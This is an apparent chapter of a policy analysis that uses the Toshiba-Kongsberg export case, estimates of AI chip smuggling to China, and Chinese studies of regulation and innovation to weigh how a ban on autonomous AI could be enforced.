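The Soviet sales broke the rules of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies agreed on goods that none of them would sell to communist countries. COCOM started work in Paris in January 1950. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty. COCOM kept secret lists of nuclear items, weapons and industrial goods with military uses, and a member generally needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item. But each government decided for itself whether to bring a sale to the committee, and COCOM could not punish a government that didn't.

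COCOM had about a dozen permanent staff, so national authorities did the checking, and their capacity varied widely. The US Commerce Department had 488 officials in its export licensing office, Japan's trade ministry had 34 inspectors for COCOM rules, and Norway had six people overseeing export licences. All three countries were democracies that had accepted the same rule, so regime type can't explain the differences.

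Companies in the stricter countries sometimes lost sales to competitors in laxer ones. In 1976 an American firm, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then relented because a French supplier offered similar machines. COCOM still rejected the sale because the French had never admitted to supplying them. Cyril Bath lost the order, and the Soviet Union got presses from France.

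### Eight milling machines for Leningrad

American sonar operators tracked Soviet submarines partly by the noise of their propellers. The Soviet Union learned this from John Walker, a KGB spy in the US Navy. To make a quieter propeller, a shipyard has to cut large, complicated curves into metal very precisely. That takes a computer-controlled milling machine that can move in many independent directions, called axes. COCOM banned the sale of machines with three or more axes.

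A Soviet trade organisation with KGB links reached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, through a small Japanese trading firm. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that Toshiba Machine supplied four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million under a 1981 deal. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that guided them. Four five-axis machines followed in a second deal, worth $10.7 million, in 1983. The companies told their governments that they were exporting simpler equipment, supposedly for a civilian site in Leningrad.

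The Norwegian state owned Kongsberg, but there is no sign that it ordered the sale, so the company counts as a private actor here. According to King's College London, Kongsberg's links to the state made investigators reluctant to pursue the case further.

The Soviet Union bought expertise along with the hardware, under contracts that included five years of servicing. According to Wrubel, engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips over eighteen months to install the first four machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. A government that captured a finished AI model could run it with much less help, but it would need experienced engineers to build the next one.

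The sales stayed secret for years, and there are two accounts of how they were discovered. In one, an employee of the trading firm tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, and wrote to COCOM when nobody paid. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and combined this with other clues. Both accounts may be true. The public found out from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987. By then, at least six of the eight machines had been running for more than two years.

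Japanese officials had missed their chance to stop the sale. The trade ministry's inspectors didn't question the licence application or notice that Toshiba Machine had shipped a different machine from the one on the permit. Wrubel also cites Japanese press reports that a ministry official wrote a memo explaining how to get around the COCOM rules. If the reports are right, Toshiba Machine, like foam makers in Hebei, had help from inside the government that was supposed to police it.

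### Penalties that came too late

American export law didn't cover Toshiba Machine or Kongsberg. The economist Bown (2023) points out that both companies designed and made their products outside the United States, so the US government depended on Japan and Norway to punish them. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Two of its employees faced arrest, and the chairman and president of its parent company resigned, although the parent denied knowing about the sales. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager with giving false information.

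Congress wanted harsher penalties. Members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted to ban imports from both companies for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that unilateral sanctions would make allies less willing to cooperate. Large American companies, including IBM and AT&T, lobbied against the ban because they relied on Toshiba's products. Congress eventually included a version of the sanctions in its 1988 trade act.

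The Japanese penalty was severe compared with those in the earlier cases. King's College London values the lost exports at more than $100 million, against illegal sales of about $28 million. A manager who foresaw that penalty and weighed the lost sales against the illegal ones would have rejected the deal if he thought discovery was more than 28 per cent likely. For the foam maker Minghe, by contrast, the maximum fine was only slightly more than the estimated saving from cheating. But Toshiba Machine's managers evidently thought they would get away with it, and no penalty could recover the machines from Leningrad.

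Japan tightened enforcement afterwards. It raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and promised to more than double its number of inspectors. Nearly three years after the affair, a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that Japan was committed to a far more rigorous system. A democracy can evidently correct weak enforcement under pressure from its allies and its own press, but by then its rival may already have the technology it needs.

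### How much quieter did the machines make Soviet submarines?

The damage to the US Navy was hard to measure, and estimates range from $1 billion to $100 billion. One Pentagon official thought that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over the next fifteen to twenty years to compensate. If so, the sales cost the United States about a thousand times what the sellers earned. The invented example valued each captured unit at 1. If each unit were worth 10 to the autocracy, the autocracy would need to capture only 8 per cent of the leakage to gain, instead of 80 per cent.

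However, the Soviet navy was already making its submarines quieter. The Los Angeles Times (1985) dated the effort to about 1975. According to Owen Cote's history of American submarine hunting, on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Victor III submarine surprised the US Navy with its low noise. It entered service in 1978, three years before the first Toshiba contract.

The Soviet Union had other suppliers. According to Toshiba's own inquiry, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, its engineers had seen French milling machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Even if some of those sales were lawful, Toshiba's eight machines were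 a small part of what was getting past export controls.

American officials replied that the submarines became silent only after the Toshiba machines arrived. Cote's history partly supports them. The Victor III had quieter internal machinery, so the tones of its propeller blades were an important way to detect it. The nine-axis machines could cut swept-back blades that reduce those tones. The Soviet navy combined the two improvements in the Akula, and one participant recalled that the whole US Navy sometimes had to turn out to keep track of a single Akula.

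The machines therefore probably mattered, mainly because the Soviet Union had already solved much of the rest of the problem. The estimate of seven to ten years covers only propellers, though, not the rest of the submarine. Both sides in the dispute also had money at stake, since Toshiba was defending $2.3 billion of American sales and the Pentagon was seeking funds for new submarines and sonar.

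The Toshiba case is also famous because the damage was exceptional. According to a magazine report cited by Wrubel, Soviet agencies had illicitly obtained some 30,000 pieces of equipment and 40,000 technical documents since the late 1970s. Most of these can't have had a comparable effect. A state can obtain a great deal of technology and still gain little from it. Wrubel also cites the political scientist Thane Gustafson, who argued that Soviet industry was poor at exploiting advanced imports.

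### AI chips and a moving set of rules

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling. The May 2025 change comes from Dodge and Hochberg, and the House vote comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
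| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and extends their scope |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
| May 2025 | It drops the AI Diffusion Rule, a planned worldwide system of chip export limits, two days before the start date |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, after which China restricts H20 imports itself |
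| January 2026 | The House votes 369–22 to control remote use of American chips abroad; the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-May |

Frequent rule changes make smuggling harder to interpret. The H20 restriction made a lawful trade illegal overnight, so the rule itself caused some of the growth in smuggling in 2025. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will now require licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries, with an exception for some buyers headquartered in the United States. If the report is right, the exception may be a weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in America had leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

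Much of the chip smuggling passed through countries that had not promised to stop it, whereas Japan and Norway had joined COCOM. In February 2025 Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case that the press linked to Nvidia chips, and prosecutors later said it involved $390 million of transactions. American companies could sell advanced chips to Singapore and Malaysia without a licence. Diversion through those countries is therefore weak evidence of how well a government would enforce a ban it had joined.

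The largest American case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. According to the indictment, he had misled a Commerce Department inspector about servers that were already in China. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, and prosecutors didn't charge the company.

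On 1 October 2026 federal agents also arrested the owner of a small Californian computer company in a case involving $300 million of servers. Taiwan had indicted nine people in another chip case the month before. The United States was actively enforcing its controls by then, but the sales in the Californian case dated from 2023 and 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department responsible for export controls, had only about $55 million a year to enforce them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. However, a democracy could easily pay for more inspectors if it considered the matter urgent, and the White House had asked for a 64 per cent increase in the bureau's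 total budget.

### How many chips reached China?

Before large-scale smuggling came to light, CNAS (2023) expected that Chinese buyers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year through smuggling. Its 2025 estimate for 2024 was much higher, with a median of 140,000 chips and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

CNAS estimated that figure by simulation because nobody knows how many smuggling operations exist or how much each one moves. The simulation picked a plausible value for each unknown, calculated the total, and repeated this many times. The spread of the totals gives the range. CNAS based the plausible values on reported cases, and modelled small-scale resale and large-scale diversion separately. As a rough check, it found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online markets, which implied a stock of about 100,000 chips, though it calls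 these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. One starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were illegally diverted and scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each seems to handle.

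The first route depends heavily on a guess about detection. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators learn of a quarter of the smuggled chips, so each known chip stands for four. If they learn of 10 per cent, each stands for ten, and at 80 per cent, only 1.25. Epoch AI based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

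Two companies, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of known cases. Megaspeed reportedly imported 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites, but Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China. The guilty plea in the Super Micro case, which came after Epoch AI published the list, makes that part of it more credible.

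The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS and both rely on much of the same reporting. The true figure could lie outside both ranges, though a trivial total would be surprising given the size of the cases that have reached court.

### What the smuggled chips add to Chinese power

Epoch AI says that the publicly alleged smuggling cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. China's stock without smuggling would therefore be roughly 1.2 million. Epoch AI also puts its median estimate of smuggled chips at about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a world stock of about 22 million. If we assume that the smuggled chips would otherwise have stayed outside China, we can use these two totals to estimate how much smuggling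 changed the balance.

| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | China's total | Smuggled share of China's total | Computing power outside China per unit inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 0% | 17 |
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 14 |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 11 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 7 |

At the median, smuggling made China's stock about 55 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, but the rest of the world still had eleven times as much computing power as China. Even at the top of the range, China remained far behind. The last column covers every country outside China, so America's own lead would be smaller.

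Smuggled chips hurt the democracy more than copied software in one respect, because a chip in Shanghai can't also be used in Texas. China's gain may therefore be someone else's loss, at least while chips are scarce. But Nvidia and the server makers still get paid, and the world's factories can replace 3 per cent of the stock fairly quickly.

How useful the chips are also depends on who holds them. The median total is comparable to what xAI, one of the leading American AI companies, had at the end of 2025. A single Chinese laboratory with all of it could train models near the frontier. But journalists found many sellers who dealt in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, and chips spread across many offices, a few hundred in each, can't train such models.

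China can also use foreign chips legally, and Epoch AI doesn't count this use in its total. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This breaks no American law, so some of the Chinese progress that people attribute to weak enforcement comes from gaps in the rule, which even perfect enforcement wouldn't close.

American chips seem to matter to Chinese developers. CNAS counted 22 notable models that were developed only in China and whose hardware was public by early 2025. Just two used Chinese chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic has been campaigning for stricter controls, so it has an interest in presenting foreign chips as decisive.

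The effect on relative power depends largely on how much smuggled hardware reaches the Chinese state. Some may reach it directly, as Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the alleged buyers in the $300 million case included the Chinese government. The state can also benefit indirectly, through private companies. According to Anthropic, American officials and journalists say that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and the Chinese army has been buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It isn't clear that the army uses the models trained on those chips, but the chips and the army's purchases presumably both add to DeepSeek's skills and revenue.

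America recovers part of the gain whenever DeepSeek publishes a model's weights. This limits China's relative advantage, though Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private.

### When the rule binds the rival too

Export controls limit a rival's access to goods but don't forbid the rival to use them. A ban on autonomous AI would bind both sides, so capture would work differently.

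Chinese law doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that are under American export controls, so dealers can advertise them and customers can install them in ordinary data centres. But under an agreed ban, a Chinese company that used leaked chips or models for autonomous AI would be breaking Chinese law. China would gain much from American leakage only if Beijing protected such companies as part of a covert state programme, like the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme.

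The export cases also make capture by a rival look more common than it would be under a ban on autonomous AI. Export controls prohibit sales that would give a rival the goods, such as the sale of a milling machine to Leningrad, so nearly every completed violation ends in capture. Most violations of an AI ban would probably be people running agents for their own purposes at home. The Toshiba and chip-smuggling cases therefore show that a rival can gain a lot from what it captures, but they don't show what share of illegal AI it would get.

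A ban would also leave rivals less to obtain, because it would end the lawful production of autonomous AI. Toshiba Machine and Nvidia made their products lawfully and in quantity, so someone only had to divert them. Under a ban, a rival could get only old models and whatever illegal laboratories managed to build. Chips are an exception because tool AI needs them too. Chip smuggling could continue under a ban and strengthen China in lawful AI, but it already happens without one.

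A ban might make expertise leak more easily. If American laboratories had to stop work on autonomous systems, some of their engineers would look for jobs, and a government with a secret programme could hire them. Customs inspections can't detect what engineers know. The Soviet shipyard needed repeated visits from foreign engineers to get its machines working, and a covert AI programme could gain more from a few experienced people than from a shipment of chips.

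American intelligence agencies could also capture models and engineers from illegal laboratories in China, and Washington could be tempted to start a secret programme of its own. The autocracy would then have an advantage only if it were better at theft or more willing to break the agreement.

If China were secretly collecting illegal American AI, it would gain from weak American enforcement and would be unlikely to complain about it. By contrast, South Korean and Japanese stations helped expose China's CFC-11 emissions because the gas harmed everyone, and Washington pressed Tokyo over Toshiba's sale because it had hurt the US Navy.

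## Whether strict control slows innovation: evidence from China

The first common reply to the argument about uneven enforcement is that a government can weaken its own country by policing it too strictly. If strict control slowed innovation in an autocracy, it would raise c<sub>A</sub>, the autocracy's cost of enforcement.

The ban would forbid the same work in every country, so an autocracy wouldn't fall behind merely because its firms stopped building autonomous AI. Strict enforcement would slow its innovation relative to a democracy's only by damaging lawful work, which could happen in four ways:

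- Over-compliance: firms give up lawful work near the line for fear of punishment.
- Emigration: researchers leave for countries where officials are less likely to suspect them.
- Lost information: the state blocks foreign websites that carry banned models, and lawful researchers lose access too.
- Political risk: investors avoid an industry that the government might turn against.

The evidence comes from Chinese policies with aims other than restricting autonomous AI, mainly website blocking and the regulation of internet companies. Emigration is the least documented effect. Unlike the bitcoin miners who left China, an AI researcher who emigrated under an agreed ban would find the banned work illegal in the new country too, and would gain only a safer place to do lawful work.

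### When firms give up lawful work

A simple calculation shows what over-compliance depends on. Suppose a lawful project is worth b to a firm. With probability p, officials mistake it for a violation, and the firm then loses the project and pays a penalty F. The firm goes ahead only if

(1 − p)·b > p·F, or equivalently p < b / (b + F).

If the project is worth 10 and the penalty is 40, the firm accepts any risk of a mistake below 20 per cent. If the government raises the penalty to 90, the firm accepts only risks below 10 per cent. The firm then drops projects with a risk between 10 and 20 per cent, although what is legal hasn't changed.

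The probability p measures how often officials punish the innocent, which is separate from how often they catch the guilty. A state with clear rules and competent inspectors could therefore be strict with little harm to lawful work. That would be difficult under a ban on autonomous AI, because a system's classification would depend on whether a person approves each step. If an employee approves fifty steps with one click, one inspector might call the system tool AI and another might call it autonomous. Chinese enforcement campaigns probably make the problem worse, because inspectors sent by Beijing to find offenders have a reason to rule against firms in doubtful cases.

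Democracies can frighten firms too, as Anthropic's shutdown for its American customers showed. The reply therefore holds only if strict control slows innovation more in China than in a democracy that enforces the same ban.

### Investors and founders after the 2021 platform rules

China's crackdown on its technology companies is the best-studied case of fear spreading through an industry. In December 2020 the Communist Party announced stronger antitrust enforcement to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", as Marco Colino recounts in *The Incursion of Antitrust into China's Platform Economy*. On 7 February 2021 the government issued guidelines limiting large online platforms' exclusive deals with sellers, favouritism toward their own products, and purchases of other companies. That April regulators fined the shopping company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, 4 per cent of its sales, and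 in October they fined the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan. In January 2022 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, closed its strategic investment department.

Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, studied how the start-ups around these giants fared. They sorted 19,196 new companies and 16,984 venture investments into 168 industries. In 41 of these, such as online payment, logistics and video games, at least one of six big platforms already had a strong presence. The researchers left out the platforms' own investments, which the guidelines restricted directly, so the figures cover only investors whom the rules didn't target.

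| Monthly average per industry | 12 months before | 12 months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, 41 exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
| New firms, 41 exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New firms, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the other industries to estimate what would have happened in the exposed industries without the rules. Monthly investments per industry rose by 1.34 in the other industries and fell by 0.35 in the exposed ones, so the estimated effect is −0.35 − 1.34 = −1.69. The number of new firms fell by 3.01 in the exposed industries and by 1.91 in the others, so the estimated effect is −3.01 + 1.91 = −1.10. The final estimates adjust for the season and for lasting differences between industries. In *When Platform Antitrust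 Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues estimate the relative loss at 22.66 per cent of investments and 17.37 per cent of new firms.

Early-stage funding fell most. Founders in the exposed industries also became less likely to copy the big platforms' business models, apparently to avoid attention from regulators later. This is close to over-compliance, because a small start-up that resembled Alibaba was still legal.

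The method assumes that nothing else affected the exposed industries in 2021. To test this, the researchers repeated the calculation 500 times, each time with 41 industries picked at random. The random groups showed an average effect near zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test can't rule out another policy that affected the same 41 industries. Those industries include blockchain applications, and Beijing was outlawing virtual-currency business in the same months.

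The loss to China as a whole was also much smaller than 22.66 per cent. The averages in the table imply about 628 investments a month across all 168 industries before the guidelines and about 784 afterwards. About 126 of those 784 were in the exposed industries. If that was 22.66 per cent less than they would otherwise have had, they lost about 37 investments a month, or between 4 and 5 per cent of the total. This estimate is too high if investors moved their money from shopping apps into other Chinese industries, and too low if the crackdown frightened investors in the other industries as well.

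The study provides little evidence about AI. Rong and colleagues excluded the industries favoured under the government's "Made in China 2025" plan, including new information technology and robotics, because state support would have distorted the comparison. A strict AI ban would matter most in those industries. Venture deals are also only a rough sign of innovation, and the data stop after a year. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the six platforms, still went on to train some of China's main AI models.

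Regulation can also discourage investment in democracies. Rong and colleagues note that researchers have found similar side effects from privacy laws in Europe and California. There is some evidence that Chinese rules frighten investors more. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (2025) found that stock markets reacted more strongly to Chinese antitrust legislation than to European or American laws, and suggests that investors expect the Chinese authority to use its discretion more freely. That supports the reply, though share prices reflect investors' fears, which may have been worse than what happened.

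Chinese regulators recently vetoed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that specialises in autonomous AI agents, citing controls on technology exports. Investors in Chinese start-ups now have to consider that Beijing may block a sale to a foreign buyer, which lowers the value of their stakes and can discourage future innovation. But the veto also kept Manus's technology out of an American competitor's hands.

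### What researchers lost when China blocked Google

In June 2014 Chinese users suddenly lost access to Google and all its services. The block might have made little difference to research, because scientific papers and patents were mostly still available through other websites and databases. In *Shadow of the Great Firewall*, Zheng and Wang (2020) tested whether it affected innovation by comparing patents that inventors in China filed in the United States with similar patents from inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, who could still use Google.

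After China blocked Google, inventors there drew less on ideas far from their own fields, and the economic value of their inventions fell. The narrowing was worse in fields close to basic science and milder for inventors with many collaborators, who could presumably ask a colleague instead. Zheng and Wang explain that Google had made known documents easier to find and had also helped inventors discover and understand material they wouldn't have thought to look for.

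*Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* finds a similar effect from an earlier event, the end of Google's search service in China after the company's dispute with the government. Innovation at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge fell in both quantity and quality, and stayed lower. The effect was larger in regions with local web filters and for firms with few other sources of foreign information. Those firms also cited fewer foreign patents, which makes lost information a more convincing explanation than a general business downturn.

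Internet blocking helped another part of the economy, however. Sun (2024), in *Damocles's Switchboard*, separates two things that blocking disrupts. Knowledge, such as a method in a scientific paper, makes workers and machines more productive. Data, such as records of what people search for, is a raw material for companies like Google and its Chinese rival Baidu. A country's output is then

Y = f(A(Kn), K, L, D)

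where K is capital, L is labour, D is data, and A is productivity, which depends on knowledge, Kn. Blocking foreign websites reduces Kn. But it raises D for domestic companies, because people who can't use Google have to give their searches to Baidu.

Sun measured the blocking with a record of daily tests, made from inside China, of whether the world's 100 most visited websites would load. Most of them became hard to reach in June 2014, just before the twenty-fifth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, and the disruption lasted about two years. The main estimates are:

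| Group | Compared with | Effect of the blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms that depend on data | Other Chinese firms | Revenue 26 per cent higher after ten quarters |
| Chinese researchers | One another, by how heavily their field relies on earlier literature | Research quality 10 per cent lower, and up to 15 per cent in the most reliant fields |
| Chinese researchers in all fields | American researchers | Research quality 22 per cent lower |

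Research quality here means citation counts, which also depend on fashion and on who can find an article. The 26 per cent is extra revenue, which a company can earn from captive customers without inventing anything. American data companies still did slightly better than Chinese ones over the same period. Losing knowledge therefore seems more likely to matter for innovation than gaining data, though AI companies might be an exception because they need both.

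The patent study and Sun's work both rely on what changed in mid-2014, so anything else that happened to Chinese research at that time could affect both results. The study of Google's earlier departure makes this less worrying.

These studies are relevant to a ban on autonomous AI only if enforcement involves blocking websites. It may well, because China could try to keep out banned open-weight models by blocking the foreign sites that host them. Blocking a few files would do little harm, but those sites also carry lawful models, data and programming tools, so blocking them entirely would resemble the loss of Google.

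The blocks could slow research more today than in 2014, when many Chinese researchers got around them with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides which website a person is visiting. Beijing has since made VPNs harder for ordinary users to get (Batke and Edelson, 2026, *Behind the Great Firewall*). But researchers in China can now use good Chinese language models, which may replace part of what Google used to provide.

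Sun also finds that the government makes exceptions for foreign organisations that could quickly damage the economy by leaving, but not for domestic researchers whose work slowly gets worse. If so, a Chinese government that enforced an AI ban too broadly might not notice the harm to its own science, or might not care enough to stop.

### Police contracts and facial recognition

Government spending on political control can also fund innovation. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. It combined records of the companies' new software with data on nearly three million government contracts and 9,267 reported episodes of local unrest.

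The first part of the study found that local police and other local security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. Bad weather keeps people from protesting, so the researchers used weather to separate the effect of unrest from other differences between places, such as faster economic growth. The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. When the weather favoured protest, places with more of this technology had less unrest than would otherwise have been likely. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in past purchases reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter.

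Beraja and colleagues also found that two years after its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers. The researchers suggest that the contracts gave companies money and access to large government datasets, which they could use to develop other products.

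Several simpler explanations don't fit the evidence. The companies that won security contracts had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. They also gained more than companies that won contracts from banks, hospitals or schools in the same kind of place, so political connections alone don't explain the result. If the winners had simply taken staff and customers from companies without contracts, those companies would have produced less, but they didn't. A security contract also roughly tripled the chance that a company would start exporting.

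This is strong evidence that repression and innovation can support each other, but it doesn't refute the reply about strict enforcement. The government was buying these companies' products, whereas under a ban it would close some AI companies and frighten others into abandoning lawful projects, with no contracts to make up for the loss. The paper also acknowledges that it couldn't test whether growth in facial recognition took people or money from other kinds of AI, or from fields outside AI. Most of the new products were probably small improvements, and ten more products for counting shoppers would add less to national power than one major advance in chip design.

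The study does suggest that enforcement could make up for some of the innovation it prevents. A government would need software that searches electricity records, customs data and network traffic to find illegal laboratories and hidden agents. It could buy that software as lawful tool AI from domestic companies, which would then have money and data for other products. An autocracy would probably buy more of it than a democracy, because fewer laws would limit what the software could search. The gain would be greatest for companies that make surveillance tools, because police photographs of faces are not much use for building a language model or designing medicines.

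Beraja and colleagues point to earlier examples of innovation under undemocratic governments, including Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany. In each case the rulers gained power from the technology and supported the people who developed it. Under an AI ban, by contrast, the government would want tool AI to flourish while criminalizing closely related work, and the same engineers would often be qualified to do both.

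### Comparing many countries

A more general version of the reply is that democracy itself makes countries inventive. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that democratic institutions help new ideas develop because they allow people to criticise and correct mistakes. Economists have tested this with data from many countries, and their results conflict.

Democracies innovate more than autocracies, but Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, found no support for the idea that becoming a democracy leads a country to innovate more. They report that this result held for several measures of innovation and several statistical methods. Democracies might innovate more simply because they tend to be richer and better educated. But Wang, Feng and colleagues, in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, found a positive effect in patent and trademark applications from 132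 countries between 1980 and 2017.

*Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) offers a way to reconcile such findings. It argues that democracy affects innovation indirectly, mainly through how well a society processes information and less through market-friendly institutions. This fits the Google studies, in which inventors suffered because they lost access to ideas. If this is right, an autocracy could imprison people for building autonomous AI without much harm to other research, as long as it didn't restrict access to scientific information.

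Academic freedom may matter more than elections. In *Academic Freedom and Innovation*, a study of 157 countries from 1900 to 2015 summarised by R&D Today, an increase of one standard deviation in academic freedom was associated with 41 per cent more patents two years later and 29 per cent more citations per patent five years later. A ban that made universities afraid to study AI agents, even for safety research, could therefore slow innovation. But governments that restrict universities usually restrict newspapers, travel and political parties as well, so it is hard to tell which restriction reduced the number of patents.

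None of this work can isolate the effect of enforcement. A democracy score combines elections, courts, press freedom and other things, and two countries with the same score may differ greatly in how strictly they police their companies. China can ignore a banned industry for years and then send in inspectors with no change in its political system, as the bitcoin and CFC-11 cases showed. China also provides little evidence for studies of what happens when a country becomes more democratic, because it has never become a democracy. To measure c<sub>A</sub>, researchers would need similar countries, or similar Chinese provinces, that enforced the same technology ban with different severity.

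### How far Chinese AI models trail American ones

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier. If political control badly damaged innovation, one might expect a gap of years. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the gap may be different in medicine or chip design.

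Epoch AI's work on how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones, updated in May 2026, is a less direct guide to how far behind China is, because it compares models by how they are released and only partly by country. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Chinese laboratories have reportedly begun to keep their best models private, so the gap could make China look further behind than it is.

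A gap of a few months neither proves nor refutes the reply, because several other things lengthen or shorten it. American export controls slow Chinese developers down by limiting their chips, while smuggled chips partly make up for this. Training on the answers of American models helps them catch up, and so does reading published research. A large supply of good engineers also helps. Two invented cases, both with a lag of five months, show the difficulty:

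| Effect on the lag, in months | Control costs nothing | Control costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of chips | +11 | +5 |
| Political control | 0 | +6 |
| Copying from American developers | −6 | −6 |
| Total lag | 5 | 5 |

Anyone who sees only the total can't tell the two cases apart. To isolate the effect of political control, they would need good independent estimates of the effects of chips and of copying. Even then, the error in each estimate could easily be larger than the effect that remains.

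The present lag also arose while China was mostly promoting AI. Developers have had to follow rules on content and user identity, but Chinese cities have subsidized them. Under the ban, officials would try to stop much of what these companies want to build. Innovation might suffer much more from that than from censorship, though it might not if the rules were clear.

The ban would also change what Chinese companies could copy. At present they can follow an American leader and avoid many of its failed experiments, so a restrictive political system may harm a follower less than a pioneer. If the ban stopped American companies from building better autonomous AI, Chinese companies would have no lawful leader to follow in that field, though they could still copy advances in tool AI. To overtake the United States in tool AI, China would have to produce more of the new ideas itself, and losing foreign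 information or early-stage funding would probably hurt that work most.

### Can a regime control politics and leave companies room?

The political scientist Jennifer Lind argues in *Autocracy 2.0* (2025) that some autocracies have learned to limit the damage that strict control does to innovation. She calls their approach "smart authoritarianism". Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China* (2026) describes it as an attempt to keep political dominance while minimising the economic harm of repression. Dartmouth's *Jennifer Lind on How China Mixes Autocracy and Innovation* (2025) summarises her main example, in which the Chinese Communist Party kept political control while fostering world-class innovation, and China became a peer competitor of the United States. Lind also stresses that autocracies differ greatly and adapt, according to George Washington University.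 Strict control may therefore slow innovation in one autocracy or decade but not in another.

In his book review *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, Bequelin (2026) doubts that strict control is compatible with growth. He notes that restrictions and corruption have usually hurt dictatorships' economies. China's rise is strong evidence that autocracies can innovate, but it doesn't show that strict control leaves innovation unharmed, because China might have advanced faster with less of it. The studies of Google suggest that it would have, at least in fields that depend on foreign science.

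If Lind is right, an autocracy may find it hard to enforce a ban strictly without hurting innovation. This is a problem for the argument that autocracies would gain from a ban, which assumes that little banned work would go on in them. In Lind's account, a smart authoritarian government succeeds economically by leaving companies alone where it can, which protects innovation. If it treated AI companies that way, inspectors would visit less often and give firms the benefit of the doubt, and more firms would break the ban. If it policed them closely enough to prevent this, it would risk frightening the lawful ones.

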